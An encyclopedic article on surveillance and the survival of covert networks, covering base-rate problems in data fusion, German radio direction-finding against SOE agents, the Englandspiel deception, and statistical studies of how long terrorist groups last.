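# Pervasive surveillance and the survival of insurgent and dissident networks

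## How surveillance finds a covert network

A covert network is a group whose members hide their membership, their links to one another or their plans from an opponent. Wartime resistance movements, insurgents, terrorist groups, drug traffickers and dissidents have all worked this way. The term reflects their exposure to an enemy or police force, whether or not their aims are just. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025), a paper on the gaps in data about such networks, points out that even persecuted minorities can form them. Secrecy is rarely complete. Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, regularly issued video statements and hid only his whereabouts.

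Opponents find covert networks through informers and searches, and increasingly through technical means. These include signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications or electronic emissions), metadata (who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said), cameras, and fingerprint or face registers. Historians, criminologists and soldiers have long asked how long a network can survive against an opponent who has many of these at once. Software that searches and combines the results has made the question more pressing.

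### From detection to capture

To destroy a network inside a population it watches, an opponent has to detect some activity, identify a person behind it, locate that person, map the person's links, act, and use what the action yields to find the next person. Any of these steps can fail. *F3EAD* (Faint and Harris, 2012), written by two serving US Army majors, describes the version that American special operations forces call "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze, disseminate".

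Detection fails when the activity leaves no record, or when the record looks like ordinary life. A meeting of conspirators, for example, may look like a gathering of friends.

Investigators can identify the wrong person even when they have physical evidence. On 19 March 2004 the FBI's laboratory matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings of 11 March to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs the error.

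Police who have identified a member of a network may still be unable to detain them. In 1913 the British government began to release hunger-striking suffragettes, militant campaigners for women's right to vote, on licence until they were fit to return to prison. The police knew who they were and posted watchers at their houses. Some still escaped, including one who walked past the watching officer in a male visitor's clothes, on the arm of the visitor's wife. *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off* (Crossley, Edwards and colleagues, 2012) retells this story and also provides some of the best figures on how secrecy changes a network.

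A map of the links between a network's members is weaker evidence than it looks. Investigators can seldom survey the members, so they draw the map from intercepted calls, arrests and seized papers, and it omits anyone who appears in none of them. *In the Shadow of Silence* warns that acting on a faulty map arguably carries higher stakes than publishing one.

Police can act on surveillance at the wrong moment. In June 2009, two Italian anti-mafia offices were watching the same drug trafficker. The Trento office had him arrested while the Reggio Calabria office was still building a case against his whole group. *Come at the king, you best not miss* (Berlusconi, 2021) attributes the mistimed arrest to miscommunication between police forces.

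Faint and Harris treat the use of captured people and material as the main effort, because it supplies the next target. Soldiers question prisoners and search documents on the spot, specialists in the theatre of war examine both again, and national agencies take the hardest material. *F3EA*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, describes this approach as a move from "targeting for effect" to "targeting to learn". The cycle stalls if prisoners know little or if one agency keeps the results to itself. It can also run quickly but achieve little. Keith Dear, replying to Faint and Harris in 2014, complained that because the process feeds itself "it continues to run and run even as it under-delivers".

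### Rare members and false alarms

When members of a network are rare in the population, even an accurate test can flag more non-members than members, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose that 100 members live among one million people, and that a test, perhaps a score computed from phone records, flags 99% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 members and about 1,000 non-members, so only about one flagged person in eleven would be a member.

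Investigators can then run a second test of the same quality on the people flagged by the first. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 99% of the 99 members, about 98 people, and 0.1% of the 1,000 innocents, which is one person. Either test alone would produce about 1,000 false leads, but the two together produce about one. This is the argument for data fusion, in which analysts or an AI combine separate sources into one picture of a person or group.

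The gain from a second test shrinks fast if the two tests tend to make the same mistakes. It depends on the chance that the second test also flags a person whom the first flagged in error.

| Tests | Members flagged | Innocent people flagged | Members as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Two tests, independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two tests, second repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 98 | 100 | 49% |
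| Two tests, second repeats half of the false alarms | 98 | 500 | 16% |

In practice, errors in different records often have a common cause. If a man lends his phone to a cousin, the call records and the location records will both point to the wrong person. Both will also miss anyone who carries no phone.

In the Mayfield case, the error got past checks meant to stop it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General names the unusual similarity of the two men's prints as a main cause, along with circular reasoning, in which examiners let Mayfield's known prints shape their reading of the print from Madrid. The Office also records that an international panel recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion and so cannot be influenced by it. Forensic Resources' *Inspector General's Report on the FBI Mayfield Error* also draws attention to the enormous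 size of the FBI's fingerprint database. A search through so many prints brings up the closest look-alikes, which a human examiner is also most likely to mistake for a match. The FBI also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, though neither fact was evidence that the print was his.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is only an assumption, and some systems have far lower rates. London's Metropolitan Police compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list of people whose identification triggers an alert or an arrest. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the system led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts, a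 rate of 0.0003%. At that rate, scanning a million people would produce about three false alarms.

Matching a face to a photograph of a known suspect is, however, much easier than judging whether a stranger secretly belongs to a network. The London figures also omit wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which might mean that errors are concentrated in one group, though the police consider the sample too small to show a significant imbalance. A system that produces few false alerts may also fail to find anyone. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reports that a separate trial scanned more than half a million faces and ended with one false positive and no arrests.

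### Four kinds of survival

A network can survive in several senses. Its members may stay free, or its cells, small units whose members know few people outside them, may stay intact. The organisation may persist while its members change, and the cause may keep its supporters after the organisation has gone.

The date at which the suffragette movement ended depends on whether one tracks its individual members, its small groups, its main organisation or its cause. In 1913 and 1914 some individuals lived as fugitives with help from a chain of safe houses. Small groups, largely unconnected to one another, carried on a campaign of arson and bombing. The main organisation, the Women's Social and Political Union, folded at the outbreak of war in 1914, after purges of its own organisers. The cause outlived it, and in 1928 women won the vote on the same terms as men.

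A cell is less likely than any one of its members to get through a year without a capture, partly because each member adds to the risk. The hazard rate is the chance that a person or group still active at the start of a period is caught or destroyed during it. Suppose a cell has ten members, each with an independent hazard rate of 2% a month. Each member's chance of staying free for a year is 0.98^12, or about 78%. The chance that all ten stay free is 0.98^120, or about 9%, because the cell must get through 120 monthly risks without a capture. The first capture will more likely than not come within four months. Either halving the monthly hazard rate to 1% or halving the cell to five people raises the chance that everyone stays free for the year to about 30%.

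These calculations leave out what happens after the first capture. *Optimizing Topological Cascade Resilience Based on the Structure of Terrorist Networks* uses a model from epidemiology, in which each captured member leads to the capture of each direct contact with some fixed probability, and those contacts may lead to the capture of theirs. The chance that a year passes with no capture at all stays at 9%, because nothing spreads until someone is captured. But the ten members' risks are now linked, and the whole cell can be lost in a single month. The constant 2% risk is also artificial, because a new method of detection raises the risk for everyone at once, and a change of habits may lower it.

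A network that survives may also lose much of its ability to act. Berlusconi studied a group of Italian drug traffickers whom police investigated in Operation Cicala. Their central figure, who was their chief link to suppliers in Spain and whose haulage company moved the drugs, was arrested in June 2009. In the roughly seven months before his arrest, the group organised nine consignments of cocaine and one of hashish, though police seized half of them. In the six and a half months after it, the group completed one importation, of 6.8 kilos of cocaine. It managed three more consignments in the first half of 2010, one of which police seized, before most members were arrested that July. The network survived the loss of its central figure by about a year, but did very little for about half of that time.

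### The trade-off between security and efficiency

If capture spreads along links, members have a reason to keep few of them, but they need some to pass on money, instructions and warnings. In 2007 the criminologist Carlo Morselli and two co-authors set out the standard version of this dilemma, the efficiency/security trade-off. They compared a drug-trafficking network with the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and argued that the balance depends on how quickly a network must act. Traffickers need quick returns and so accept more contact and more central coordination, while people with an ideological aim can wait. Crossley and colleagues doubt that criminals and militants differ so clearly. Political groups also need money and speed, and the Provisional IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, robbed banks and smuggled goods to fund itself.

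Researchers usually measure the trade-off using density and efficiency, both of which appear in *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of a Brazilian police intelligence network. Density is the number of links divided by the number possible, or 2E/(N(N−1)) for N people and E links. Efficiency is the average, over all pairs of people, of one divided by the number of steps between them. If ten people all know one another, there are 45 links and both measures equal 1. If the same ten form a ring, each in touch with two others, density falls to 0.22 and efficiency to 0.49. If a captured member exposes each contact with a probability of 20%, the first capture leads directly to an average of 1.8 more in the fully connected network and 0.4 in the ring.

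Scholars disagree about whether secrecy always favours the ring. Everton and Cunningham, in *Dark network resilience in a hostile environment*, describe two conflicting hypotheses, one predicting sparse and decentralised networks and the other the opposite. Crossley and colleagues trace the disagreement to different assumptions about the likelihood of a breach. Those who expect few links focus on the damage after a member is caught, while those who expect many focus on preventing members from being caught, since close ties build trust and hold people to their commitments. Cells are a compromise, with many links among their own members and few to the rest of the network.

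Crossley and colleagues then tested the idea on a Home Office file of 1,214 people who appeared in British courts over suffragette activity between 1906 and 1914, counting a tie between any two people who appeared in court together. In the four earlier phases of the campaign, when most activists wanted to be arrested for the publicity, the average defendant had between 40 and 92 ties. In 1913 and 1914, when activists were trying to stay anonymous, the average was 9, and the network had broken into many small clusters. The direction of the change fits the trade-off, but its size is harder to interpret, because a mass arrest at a demonstration gives every defendant many ties, and people who evaded arrest are missing from the file. The Union's leadership was also in crisis, which could have scattered its activists without any plan for secrecy.

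Two other results fit the theory less well. About 77% of the defendants in the last phase were in court for the first time, so the movement was still open to newcomers as it went underground. The number of separate court sessions also rose considerably. The network was carrying out more attacks even though it scored worse on formal efficiency, which suggests that the score measures coordination better than output.

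Leaders also cannot simply order a safer structure. The Provisional IRA adopted cells in the 1970s to improve its security, but its South Armagh Brigade refused to change. Elsewhere, the cells were part of families and neighbourhoods where people already knew who belonged. Only the units in Britain were well isolated, because distance kept them apart.

Police pressure seems to thin networks out. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, followed a group that decentralised under intense police attention. They suggested that this flexibility, usually seen as resilience, may have made the group's downfall worse. In Operation Cicala, the average number of collaborators per member dropped from 4.6 to 3.2 after the key arrest. Berlusconi contrasts this with another trafficking network, which police watched continually without acting against it, and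 which moved towards efficiency and higher profits. DAIS's *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks*, a defence research summary covering 11 attacks, reports that connections grew as the year of the attack approached and fell sharply afterwards. It attributes the fall to disruption by law enforcement, so a network may be sparse because arrests have broken it up rather than because its members chose caution.

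Historical cases seldom show how similar groups fare under different levels of pressure. In *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (2026), Manzi and Calderoni simulated this with a model of a drug-trafficking organisation, calibrated on a police investigation in Naples. They ran cautious, intermediate and efficient versions 1,000 times each under every arrest scenario, over five simulated years. With no major police operation, about 85% of the efficient groups and fewer than half of the cautious ones survived all five years. After one operation that removed 10% of members, the figures were 49% and 17%. When the operation removed 60%, the cautious groups survived slightly more often than the efficient ones, at 12% against 10%.

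The cautious groups did better once the model assumed that their low profile spared them some police attention, outlasting the efficient groups at every level of arrests above 10%. This advantage depends on how much attention the researchers assumed caution would avert. The model also describes a business. About 97% of the simulated collapses came when a group could no longer cover its costs, often after arrests had removed the people who earned its money. A resistance movement that pays no wages might survive with little money for much longer than a drug ring.

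## Radio direction-finding and the resistance in occupied Europe, 1940 to 1944

Most resistance movements in occupied Europe could not fight without weapons, explosives and instructions from outside. In the west much of this came from the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a secret service that Britain set up in July 1940 to organise sabotage and revolt. SOE sent in agents by parachute or boat, and each of its networks, known as circuits, had to tell London where and when an aircraft should drop supplies. The Germans watched the post, and a message sent without radio might take months. Foot (1966) concludes in *SOE in France*, the British official history, that no long-term circuit could work without a quick means of reaching London. By June 1944 SOE had more than 150 radio sets in France.

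The usual radio set weighed thirty pounds, fitted into a suitcase and had a weak signal of at most 20 watts. The operator strung out seventy feet of aerial and tapped out enciphered messages in Morse code. The cipher hid what the messages said, but the Germans used direction-finding to locate the transmitter, measuring the direction of its signal from several points.

### How the Germans located a transmitter

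This was the job of the Funkabwehr, the German radio defence service, which was really two services, one belonging to the high command of the armed forces and the other to Heinrich Himmler's uniformed police. The fullest account of both is *The Funkabwehr* (1946), by their British counterpart, the Radio Security Service (R.S.S.), drawn mainly from interrogations of captured German staff. In *German D/F and Intercepting System against Illicit Transmitters* (1945), Novotny, Hockauf and Grachegg described the work as they had known it in Norway.

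Operators at fixed stations searched the short-wave bands for signals they could not identify as military or commercial. They usually heard the home station in Britain first, then needed about two weeks to find the agent answering it. They recognised clandestine traffic largely by its procedure, so they could miss a set that followed unfamiliar rules. A transmitter belonging to Milorg, the Norwegian military resistance, worked in Oslo from the spring of 1944, well within range of the German station there, but no German operator ever reported it. Norwegian police by chance caught its operator in February 1945.

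Once a station identified a suspect signal, direction-finders hundreds of kilometres away took bearings on it, and an office in Berlin plotted where the lines crossed. According to Novotny and colleagues, the plotted position was accurate to between 30 and 50 km. At a distance of 600 km, an error of three degrees moves the line by 31 km and five degrees by 52 km, so even fairly good bearings would leave a large area to search.

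Two or three cars then drove into that area to pick up the ground wave, the part of the signal that travels along the ground and soon fades. Their bearings cut the error to one or two kilometres. Reducing the search radius from 40 km to 1.5 km shrinks the area from about 5,000 square kilometres to about seven. Men carrying small receivers in suitcases or under their clothes then searched the smaller area on foot. Until a receiver worn on a belt came into use in 1943, teams in towns could seldom narrow the location further than a block of houses.

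The hunt for transmitters often failed. The police could relay a suspect signal by telephone line to all their direction-finders, which took bearings on it simultaneously, but the armed forces mostly lacked such lines. The two services' Paris offices had almost no contact with each other. The Funkabwehr once located and arrested an agent whom the Abwehr, German military intelligence, was already using without the agent's knowledge. In August 1942 all the police mobile teams in France joined a sweep of the unoccupied south, but few of the men spoke French, their cover was poor, and they closed only about six stations. R.S.S. found that teams often needed weeks or months to locate a set with any precision, and that their complete or partial failures probably far outnumbered their successes.

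During the war, London received several reports, apparently from separate sources, of a huge listening centre in Paris that could detect a new signal within two minutes and lead a team to the exact building in under a quarter of an hour. After the war R.S.S. could find no such organisation, and concluded that the Germans had spread the story to frighten operators off the air. Foot still wrote in 1966 that operators who transmitted for long in a big town could expect a detection van outside within half an hour, and attributed this to the experience of French operators. His account and R.S.S.'s may not conflict, because a team that was already hunting a set could reach the right district quickly and still take weeks to find the house.

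The totals are also uncertain, because the German witnesses contradicted one another. One credited the Funkabwehr with six captures in Greece and another with fourteen. The Funkabwehr caught about twelve agents in the Netherlands and Belgium, mostly from late 1943 on. The technicians in Oslo counted about twelve sets seized in Norway in 1944.

### The claim that an operator lasted six weeks

Popular histories often say that an SOE wireless operator in France could expect to last six weeks. Malcher's *SOE Wireless Operators in France* says that the French section warned volunteers they would survive six weeks "with a bit of luck", but it cites no document for this. The National Army Museum's web page *Special Operations Executive* presents the warning as a statistic, with a quiz question about an operator's "average life expectancy". Libre Résistance's *SOE action in France* says that recruits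 were told their chances were about even, and that roughly three in four survived. None of these accounts traces the six weeks to a count of operators, and recruiters may have had good reason to make the job sound as dangerous as possible.

If operators lasted six weeks on average and their risk of capture was constant, the Germans would have caught about half of those still free each month, and only about 1% would have lasted six months. Yet Georges Bégué transmitted from unoccupied France for six months in 1941, and Pierre Le Chêne evaded the direction-finders for more than seven months in 1942, according to Malcher, in *SOE Circuit Organiser Alfred Wilkinson*. Yvonne Cormeau arrived in August 1943 and was still working when the Germans left a year later.

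Histories focus on the people who lasted, so overall losses are a better test. West's *Secret War* compares several counts of losses in F Section, the part of SOE that worked in France independently of Charles de Gaulle's Free French, including one by R. A. Bourne-Paterson, the section's planning officer, and another by the writer E. H. Cookridge.

| Count | Agents sent | Captured or killed | Share lost | Returned from captivity |
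|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourne-Paterson | 393 | 119 | 30% | 17 |
| Cookridge | 480 | 130 | 27% | 26 |
| Foot | just over 400 | over 100 | about 25% | 26 |

West considers all these figures too low and lists the fates of 152 agents. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with an average survival of six weeks. If agents spent an average of eight months in France, a 30% loss would mean that about 4% of those still active were lost each month. The counts include organisers and couriers, and operators probably ran a higher risk, but even at three times that rate operators would have lasted more than seven months on average.

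The danger varied over the four years, so the six-week figure may describe the worst places and months, but it does not fit the war as a whole. By September 1941 F Section had sent about twenty agents into the unoccupied zone. A year later most of them were in prison or on the run, and only two of the four who had been given transmitters had survived. Foot says the Germans caught almost all the early operators because the operators spent several hours a day on the air. In September 1943 one of SOE's security staff wrote that a new plan with less regular transmission times was removing a main cause of losses, but the plan took a long time to reach everyone. That winter Yolande Beekman was still transmitting from one place, at the same hour on the same three days each week, and the Germans found her set. Agents who arrived in the summer of 1944 had to survive only weeks before the Allied armies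 reached them.

The counts also leave out most of the people who were caught. SOE sent in organisers, instructors and radio operators, and local volunteers hid them, carried messages and moved weapons. In June 1943 the Germans began to break up PROSPER, a very large circuit around Paris that had just received 190 containers of supplies in nine days. It lost twelve SOE agents, and some of those involved estimated that around 1,500 local people were arrested.

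### How the Germans traced the Red Orchestra

The Germans called a group of Soviet spy rings in western Europe the Red Orchestra (Rote Kapelle). According to Percy's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 5)*, the hunt for them began on 26 June 1941, four days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, when a German station picked up an unknown transmitter using the call sign PTX. In September the searchers still could not tell whether it was in northern Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium or northern France.

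Meanwhile the German searchers found three more transmitters in Berlin. They prepared a raid in October but bungled it, and a lookout warned the group, which stayed off the air until February. The searchers then returned to PTX, which they placed first in Bruges and then, in mid-November, in Brussels. An officer flew over the city with direction-finding equipment while teams worked through the streets. The spies made the search easier by transmitting for very long periods. The Germans raided the house on the night of 13 December, five and a half months after they first heard the signal.

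Direction-finding had led the Germans to the house in Brussels, but alone it had failed to catch the Berlin group. Documents from the house did more damage than the loss of the radio, because they helped German codebreakers read old messages that the listening stations had stored. In July 1942 the codebreakers deciphered a message from the previous October that contained the addresses of three leading members of the Berlin group, Harro Schulze-Boysen, Arvid Harnack and Adam Kuckhoff. The police arrested Schulze-Boysen at the end of August, and interrogation under torture led them to others. A related ring in Switzerland, out of reach of the German police, kept transmitting until late 1943.

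### The Englandspiel

In the Netherlands the Germans used captured radios to lure in more agents, an operation they called the Englandspiel, or "England game". TracesOfWar's *England game* describes how it began.

On the night of 6 November 1941, SOE dropped two Dutch agents near Ommen. Huub Lauwers was a radio operator, and Thijs Taconis was to recruit saboteurs. Their forged identity cards had obvious faults, they wore identical clothes, and their silver coins were no longer valid. Lauwers's radio did not work properly until January. Soon afterwards the Germans detected transmissions from The Hague but could not yet read them.

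The Germans also had an informer, George Ridderhof, who was working for Hermann Giskes, the Abwehr's head of counter-espionage in the Netherlands. Taconis had met a reserve officer who trusted Ridderhof. Ridderhof reported that London would soon drop weapons. Giskes doubted this at first and wrote that Ridderhof could take his story to the North Pole, which gave the German operation its code name, Nordpol. Ridderhof then offered to supply a lorry for the weapons, which arrived on 2 March 1942.

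Four days later the Germans arrested Lauwers in a block of flats that direction-finding teams had identified. He was carrying three enciphered messages. On 9 March they arrested Taconis and his group. The Germans already knew a good deal about British codes, because an earlier operator had kept old messages in both plain and enciphered form, and other prisoners had talked.

SOE had told Lauwers that if he was captured he could transmit for the Germans, as long as he left out his security check, a deliberate mistake that showed he was free. His check was an error in every sixteenth letter. On 19 March he sent his first message under German control, without the check. The foreign intelligence service MI6, which then received SOE's radio traffic, noticed the omission and told SOE. Charles Blizard, who ran SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or bad reception. He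 postponed the arrival of the next agent but let a delivery of supplies go ahead.

After a short postponement, SOE dropped Nol Baatsen on the night of 27 March, and Ridderhof was waiting for him with the correct password. The Germans told Baatsen that someone in England had betrayed him, and in his shock he gave them many details. Four more men landed two nights later. One died on landing, but the other three, including the radio operator Han Jordaan, were at first free. Three more agents followed in April.

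London then helped the Germans find the new agents by telling Taconis's group, which was already in prison, to contact one of them at an address in Haarlem. A Dutch policeman working for the Germans went there and posed as a member of the resistance. The agent's arrest led the Germans to a meeting in Utrecht, where they found a telephone number for Jordaan. Another informer rang it, pretending to call on behalf of a friend, and trapped him. By 9 May the Germans had caught every one of these agents who had survived the landing.

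Jordaan gave up his code but withheld his security check. When the first German message on his set lacked the check, London told him to teach another operator to use it and reminded him not to forget his own. The Germans now knew that he had held something back, and he had little choice but to reveal it. Lauwers, meanwhile, tried to slip the word "caught" into meaningless groups of letters.

The drops continued until May 1943. The Germans eventually ran fourteen radio links with London, using six operators, and so chose or knew in advance where new agents would land. They captured 54 agents in all. About 50 died, most of them executed despite Giskes's promises to Lauwers. Two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped at the end of August 1943 and sent a warning through Switzerland. In March 1944, with the deception failing, Giskes recommended ending it, and the Germans sent London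 a mocking farewell.

### Why London kept sending agents

Blizard's excuse had some basis, because free operators often left out their checks too. Bégué had ignored his for months. Foot prints a telegram sent in March 1944 from the set of Harry Peulevé, an F Section agent who was still free. London marked it as missing both of the checks that operators carried by then. If enough genuine messages lacked the check, a single omission was weak evidence of capture.

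A run of omissions was much stronger evidence than a single one. Lauwers had sent 17 messages while free, and every one had contained the check. If bad reception or carelessness spoiled the check in one message out of five, and each failure was independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be about 0.03%. The true figure would be higher because a faulty set could spoil several messages in a row, but such a run should still have prompted an investigation. SOE assessed each message separately and never looked for a pattern.

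MI6 had the same weak warning signs and handled them better. In February 1942 the Germans made a captured MI6 operator in the Netherlands, Willem van der Reyden, send a message. He left out his security check, and MI6 broke off contact.

Institutional pressure probably explains part of the difference. SOE was young and growing fast, and it had to prove its worth to sceptical generals and to MI6, which regarded its staff as amateurs. The officers who decided whether a circuit was still free had built it themselves and wanted it to succeed. SOE set up a signals security section in 1942, but according to Foot it spent most of its time on technical questions and had little daily contact with the sections that ran agents.

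The darker theory is that London knew and sacrificed the agents to mislead the Germans, perhaps about where the Allies would invade, but it is hard to see what London gained that would justify such heavy losses. Britain was using captured German spies to mislead Germany, and Lauwers believed for months that London was deceiving the Germans through him too. He was encouraged when London postponed the first agent and when the first delivery turned out to be poor. But the later drops handed over real agents who knew about SOE's training and staff, and London even gave the Germans the address of a man they had not yet found.

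SOE made the same mistake in France on a smaller scale. Malcher, in *SOE wireless operator Adolphe Rabinovitch*, describes how the Germans used a radio captured with two Canadian agents to ask for more agents. In February 1944 SOE dropped three near Chartres, into German hands. Percy attributes the Dutch disaster to naivety and says that the section later tried to hide its errors. Such concealment would help explain why the theory of a deliberate sacrifice has lasted. The evidence fits better with a blunder that SOE had strong reasons not to recognise.

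### What direction-finding achieved and who survived

The Englandspiel caught 54 agents, far more than the dozen or so whom direction-finders caught in the Netherlands and Belgium. This comparison somewhat understates the role of direction-finding, which helped to catch Lauwers and so to start the Englandspiel. But Ridderhof was already close to Taconis, and the later arrests came from captured radios, prisoners and informers. In France, collaborators posed as agents or as airmen on the run to infiltrate the circuits. Michael Trotobas, who led a successful sabotage circuit around Lille, died in November 1943 after the Germans forced a captured agent to reveal the address of his safe house.

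An SOE security officer concluded the opposite in September 1943, writing that the detection of radio operators caused more casualties than infiltrators did. But SOE had not yet recognised its losses in the Netherlands, the largest case of infiltration, so the officer's view left them out. Percy suspects that histories of SOE have exaggerated the power of German direction-finding in the early years because it was a more honourable explanation than poor training and security.

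Direction-finding also harmed resistance networks when it led to no captures. Operators had to send less and keep moving, which slowed the work of their circuits. The Germans also learned from their listening stations how many radio links existed, roughly where they were and how fast their number was growing. R.S.S. judged that this information helped the Germans most in France, the Netherlands and Greece, where the radio teams worked fairly closely with the security services. It helped least in Italy and Norway, where the security services distrusted the radio teams or had little to do with them.

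Some networks survived because the Germans could detect their transmissions but could not reach the transmitters. In the occupied Soviet Union, partisans transmitted from remote places defended by armed bands, and the police radio company at Minsk, whose close-range teams had no vehicles, was powerless against them. In south-western France, the circuit led by George Starr, for whom Cormeau worked, lasted until the liberation, when he was practically in control of Toulouse. Caution between agents probably helped. A few days after she arrived, Cormeau saw Francis Cammaerts, another agent she knew, on a crowded train and tried to catch his eye, but he gave no sign of knowing her. Several early agents had been caught because they stopped to talk to a friend whom the police were already following.

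However, Novotny and colleagues noticed a drawback of isolation in the Soviet operators they hunted. Those who parachuted into Germany worked alone, which often saved them from betrayal. But if the Gestapo caught one, it could easily keep his radio transmitting because nobody else was there to warn Moscow. In Norway this trick was almost useless, since other members of the organisation quickly told the home station about an arrest. SOE's Dutch section had no such warning in 1942 because almost everything it heard from its agents came through radios that the Germans controlled.

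## How long clandestine groups lasted, 1970 to the 2010s

It is hard to judge how much German surveillance shortened the lives of SOE's circuits without knowing how long clandestine groups usually last. The largest datasets on group lifespans cover terrorist groups since about 1970. Before these existed, scholars relied on a 1992 encyclopedia article by the political scientist David Rapoport, who estimated that of modern terrorist organisations "perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year". He added that nearly half of the rest were gone by their tenth year.

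Dozens of later works repeated the 90% figure, and one raised it to "well over 90 percent". Few writers noticed that Rapoport's 2004 edition applied it only to left-wing groups. The figure matters for policy because if most groups end within months anyway, governments may gain little from killing their leaders.

### Testing the 90% estimate

Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked that claim against the eight largest global data sets. Four of them draw on attack records kept by RAND, an American research institute. Seth Jones and Martin Libicki compiled one, and Jodi Vittori compiled another. The third is a reworking of the Jones and Libicki data by Gaibulloev and Sandler (2012), in *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations*. Phillips built the fourth from RAND and other records.

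Three more datasets come from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a larger record of attacks. Laura Dugan assembled the first, Young and Dugan (2014) refined it for *Survival of the Fittest*, and Miller (2016) extended the coverage to 2013 in *Patterns of Collective Desistance from Terrorism*. The last dataset, from Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer's *On the Duration and Sustainability of Transnational Terrorist Organizations* (2010), uses ITERATE, which covers only attacks involving more than one country, such as the bombing of a foreign consulate.

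| Data set | Period | Groups | Lasted a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 1968–2006 | 648 | 25% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 1970–2007 | 586 | 26% |
| Phillips | 1987–2005 | 633 | 28% |
| Vittori | 1968–2007 | 100, sampled from 897 | 59% |
| Blomberg and colleagues | 1968–2007 | 1,414 | 67% |
| Young and Dugan | 1970–2010 | 2,223 | 68% |
| Miller | 1970–2013 | 2,437 | 71% |
| Dugan | 1970–2007 | over 2,000 | 74% |

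No data set has a figure near 90%. The average of 52% is unrepresentative because three of the figures are close to 25% and the other five are between 59% and 74%.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each researcher counted as a group. The three low figures come from lists of about 600 groups, and small, short-lived groups are the easiest to overlook. Without those three lists, the average rises to 68%. The longer lists may overcount short-lived groups, because some of the names may be aliases or cells of a larger organisation, and an alias used for a single attack looks like a group that ended immediately. The GTD also includes drug cartels.

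Gaibulloev and Sandler checked the RAND names by hand because the same organisation could appear under several spellings, as the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba did. The choice of database explains only part of the difference in survival estimates. Vittori also used RAND records, but started from a longer list and found that 59% of groups lasted a year or less.

### The risk after the first year

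Phillips also looked at the groups that survived their first year. In the Jones and Libicki data, 62% of them did not reach their tenth birthday. Of 100 new groups, then, 75 would survive the first year and about 29 would reach ten. If the risk was the same in each of the nine years between, the hazard rate was about 10% a year, because 0.9^9 is roughly 0.38. The same calculation for other data sets gives:

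| Figures used | Ended in first year | Yearly hazard rate, years 2 to 10 | Reached ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapoport's estimate | 90% | 7% | 5% |
| Dugan | 74% | 15% | 6% |
| Jones and Libicki | 25% | 10% | 29% |
| Phillips | 28% | 9% | 30% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler, as counted by Phillips | 26% | 5% | 48% |

Rapoport was too pessimistic about the first year, but Dugan's much larger collection gives almost the same share of groups reaching ten.

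The last row is probably too favourable. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that 56% of first-year survivors ended within ten years, while Phillips counts 35% in the same data. The difference probably comes from young groups that were still active when the data stopped in 2007. Gaibulloev and Sandler say that about 68% of all their groups lasted ten years or less, yet only 63% had ended at all, so their count must include some that were still active. Phillips seems to count those groups as survivors, although some would have ended within ten years. The two counts imply a yearly hazard rate of 5% to 9%.

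The risk of being destroyed was lower than these rates, which also include endings that were not defeats. Of the 371 groups in Gaibulloev and Sandler's data that ended, 25 had won and 106 had moved into politics, together more than a third.

Blomberg and colleagues estimated a median lifespan of between 1.7 and 3 years for all the groups they studied, and between 5.2 and 7.3 years for those that attacked more than once. Across the whole sample, the longer a group had been active, the more likely it was to survive the next year. Among repeat attackers, the risk of ending rose with age, though the researchers acknowledge that leaving out groups that attacked only once biases the result in that direction.

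The hazard rate can fall even if no group learns to protect itself, because the more fragile groups end first. Suppose half of all new groups face an 80% risk of ending each year and the other half a 10% risk. Then 45% of all groups would end in the first year, 23% of the remainder in the second, and 13% of those still left in the third.

### What long-lived groups had in common

Gaibulloev and Sandler estimated how different features changed a group's chance of ending in a given year. That chance averaged about 6% (371 endings in roughly 5,900 years of group activity). Having a base in one more country lowered it by about one percentage point, and having 10% more members lowered it by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Left-wing and nationalist groups were two to three points more likely to end in a given year than religious ones.

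Groups lasted longer in countries with more tropical land, presumably because jungle gave them cover. They did not last as long in landlocked countries, where moving people and weapons across the border is harder. Average elevation made no clear difference. When the researchers excluded groups that had won or entered politics, the results for size, ideology and tropical land held, but those for extra bases and landlocked countries did not.

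*What explains the survival of terrorist groups?* (Phillips, 2016), a review of ten quantitative studies, found that size and alliances with other groups were repeatedly associated with longer life. Both may partly be results of survival. Gaibulloev and Sandler measured each group's membership at its peak, and a group that lasts twenty years has more time to grow and find allies than one that lasts two.

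The same difficulty affects the most surprising result about police pressure. *Only the Bad Die Young* (Suttmoeller, Chermak and Freilich, 2015) covers the American far right, most of whose groups are nonviolent. Of about 6,000 groups active between 1990 and 2008, only 550 lasted more than three years. At a constant rate, this would mean losing about 55% of the surviving groups each year, although groups founded near the end of the period had no chance to reach three years.

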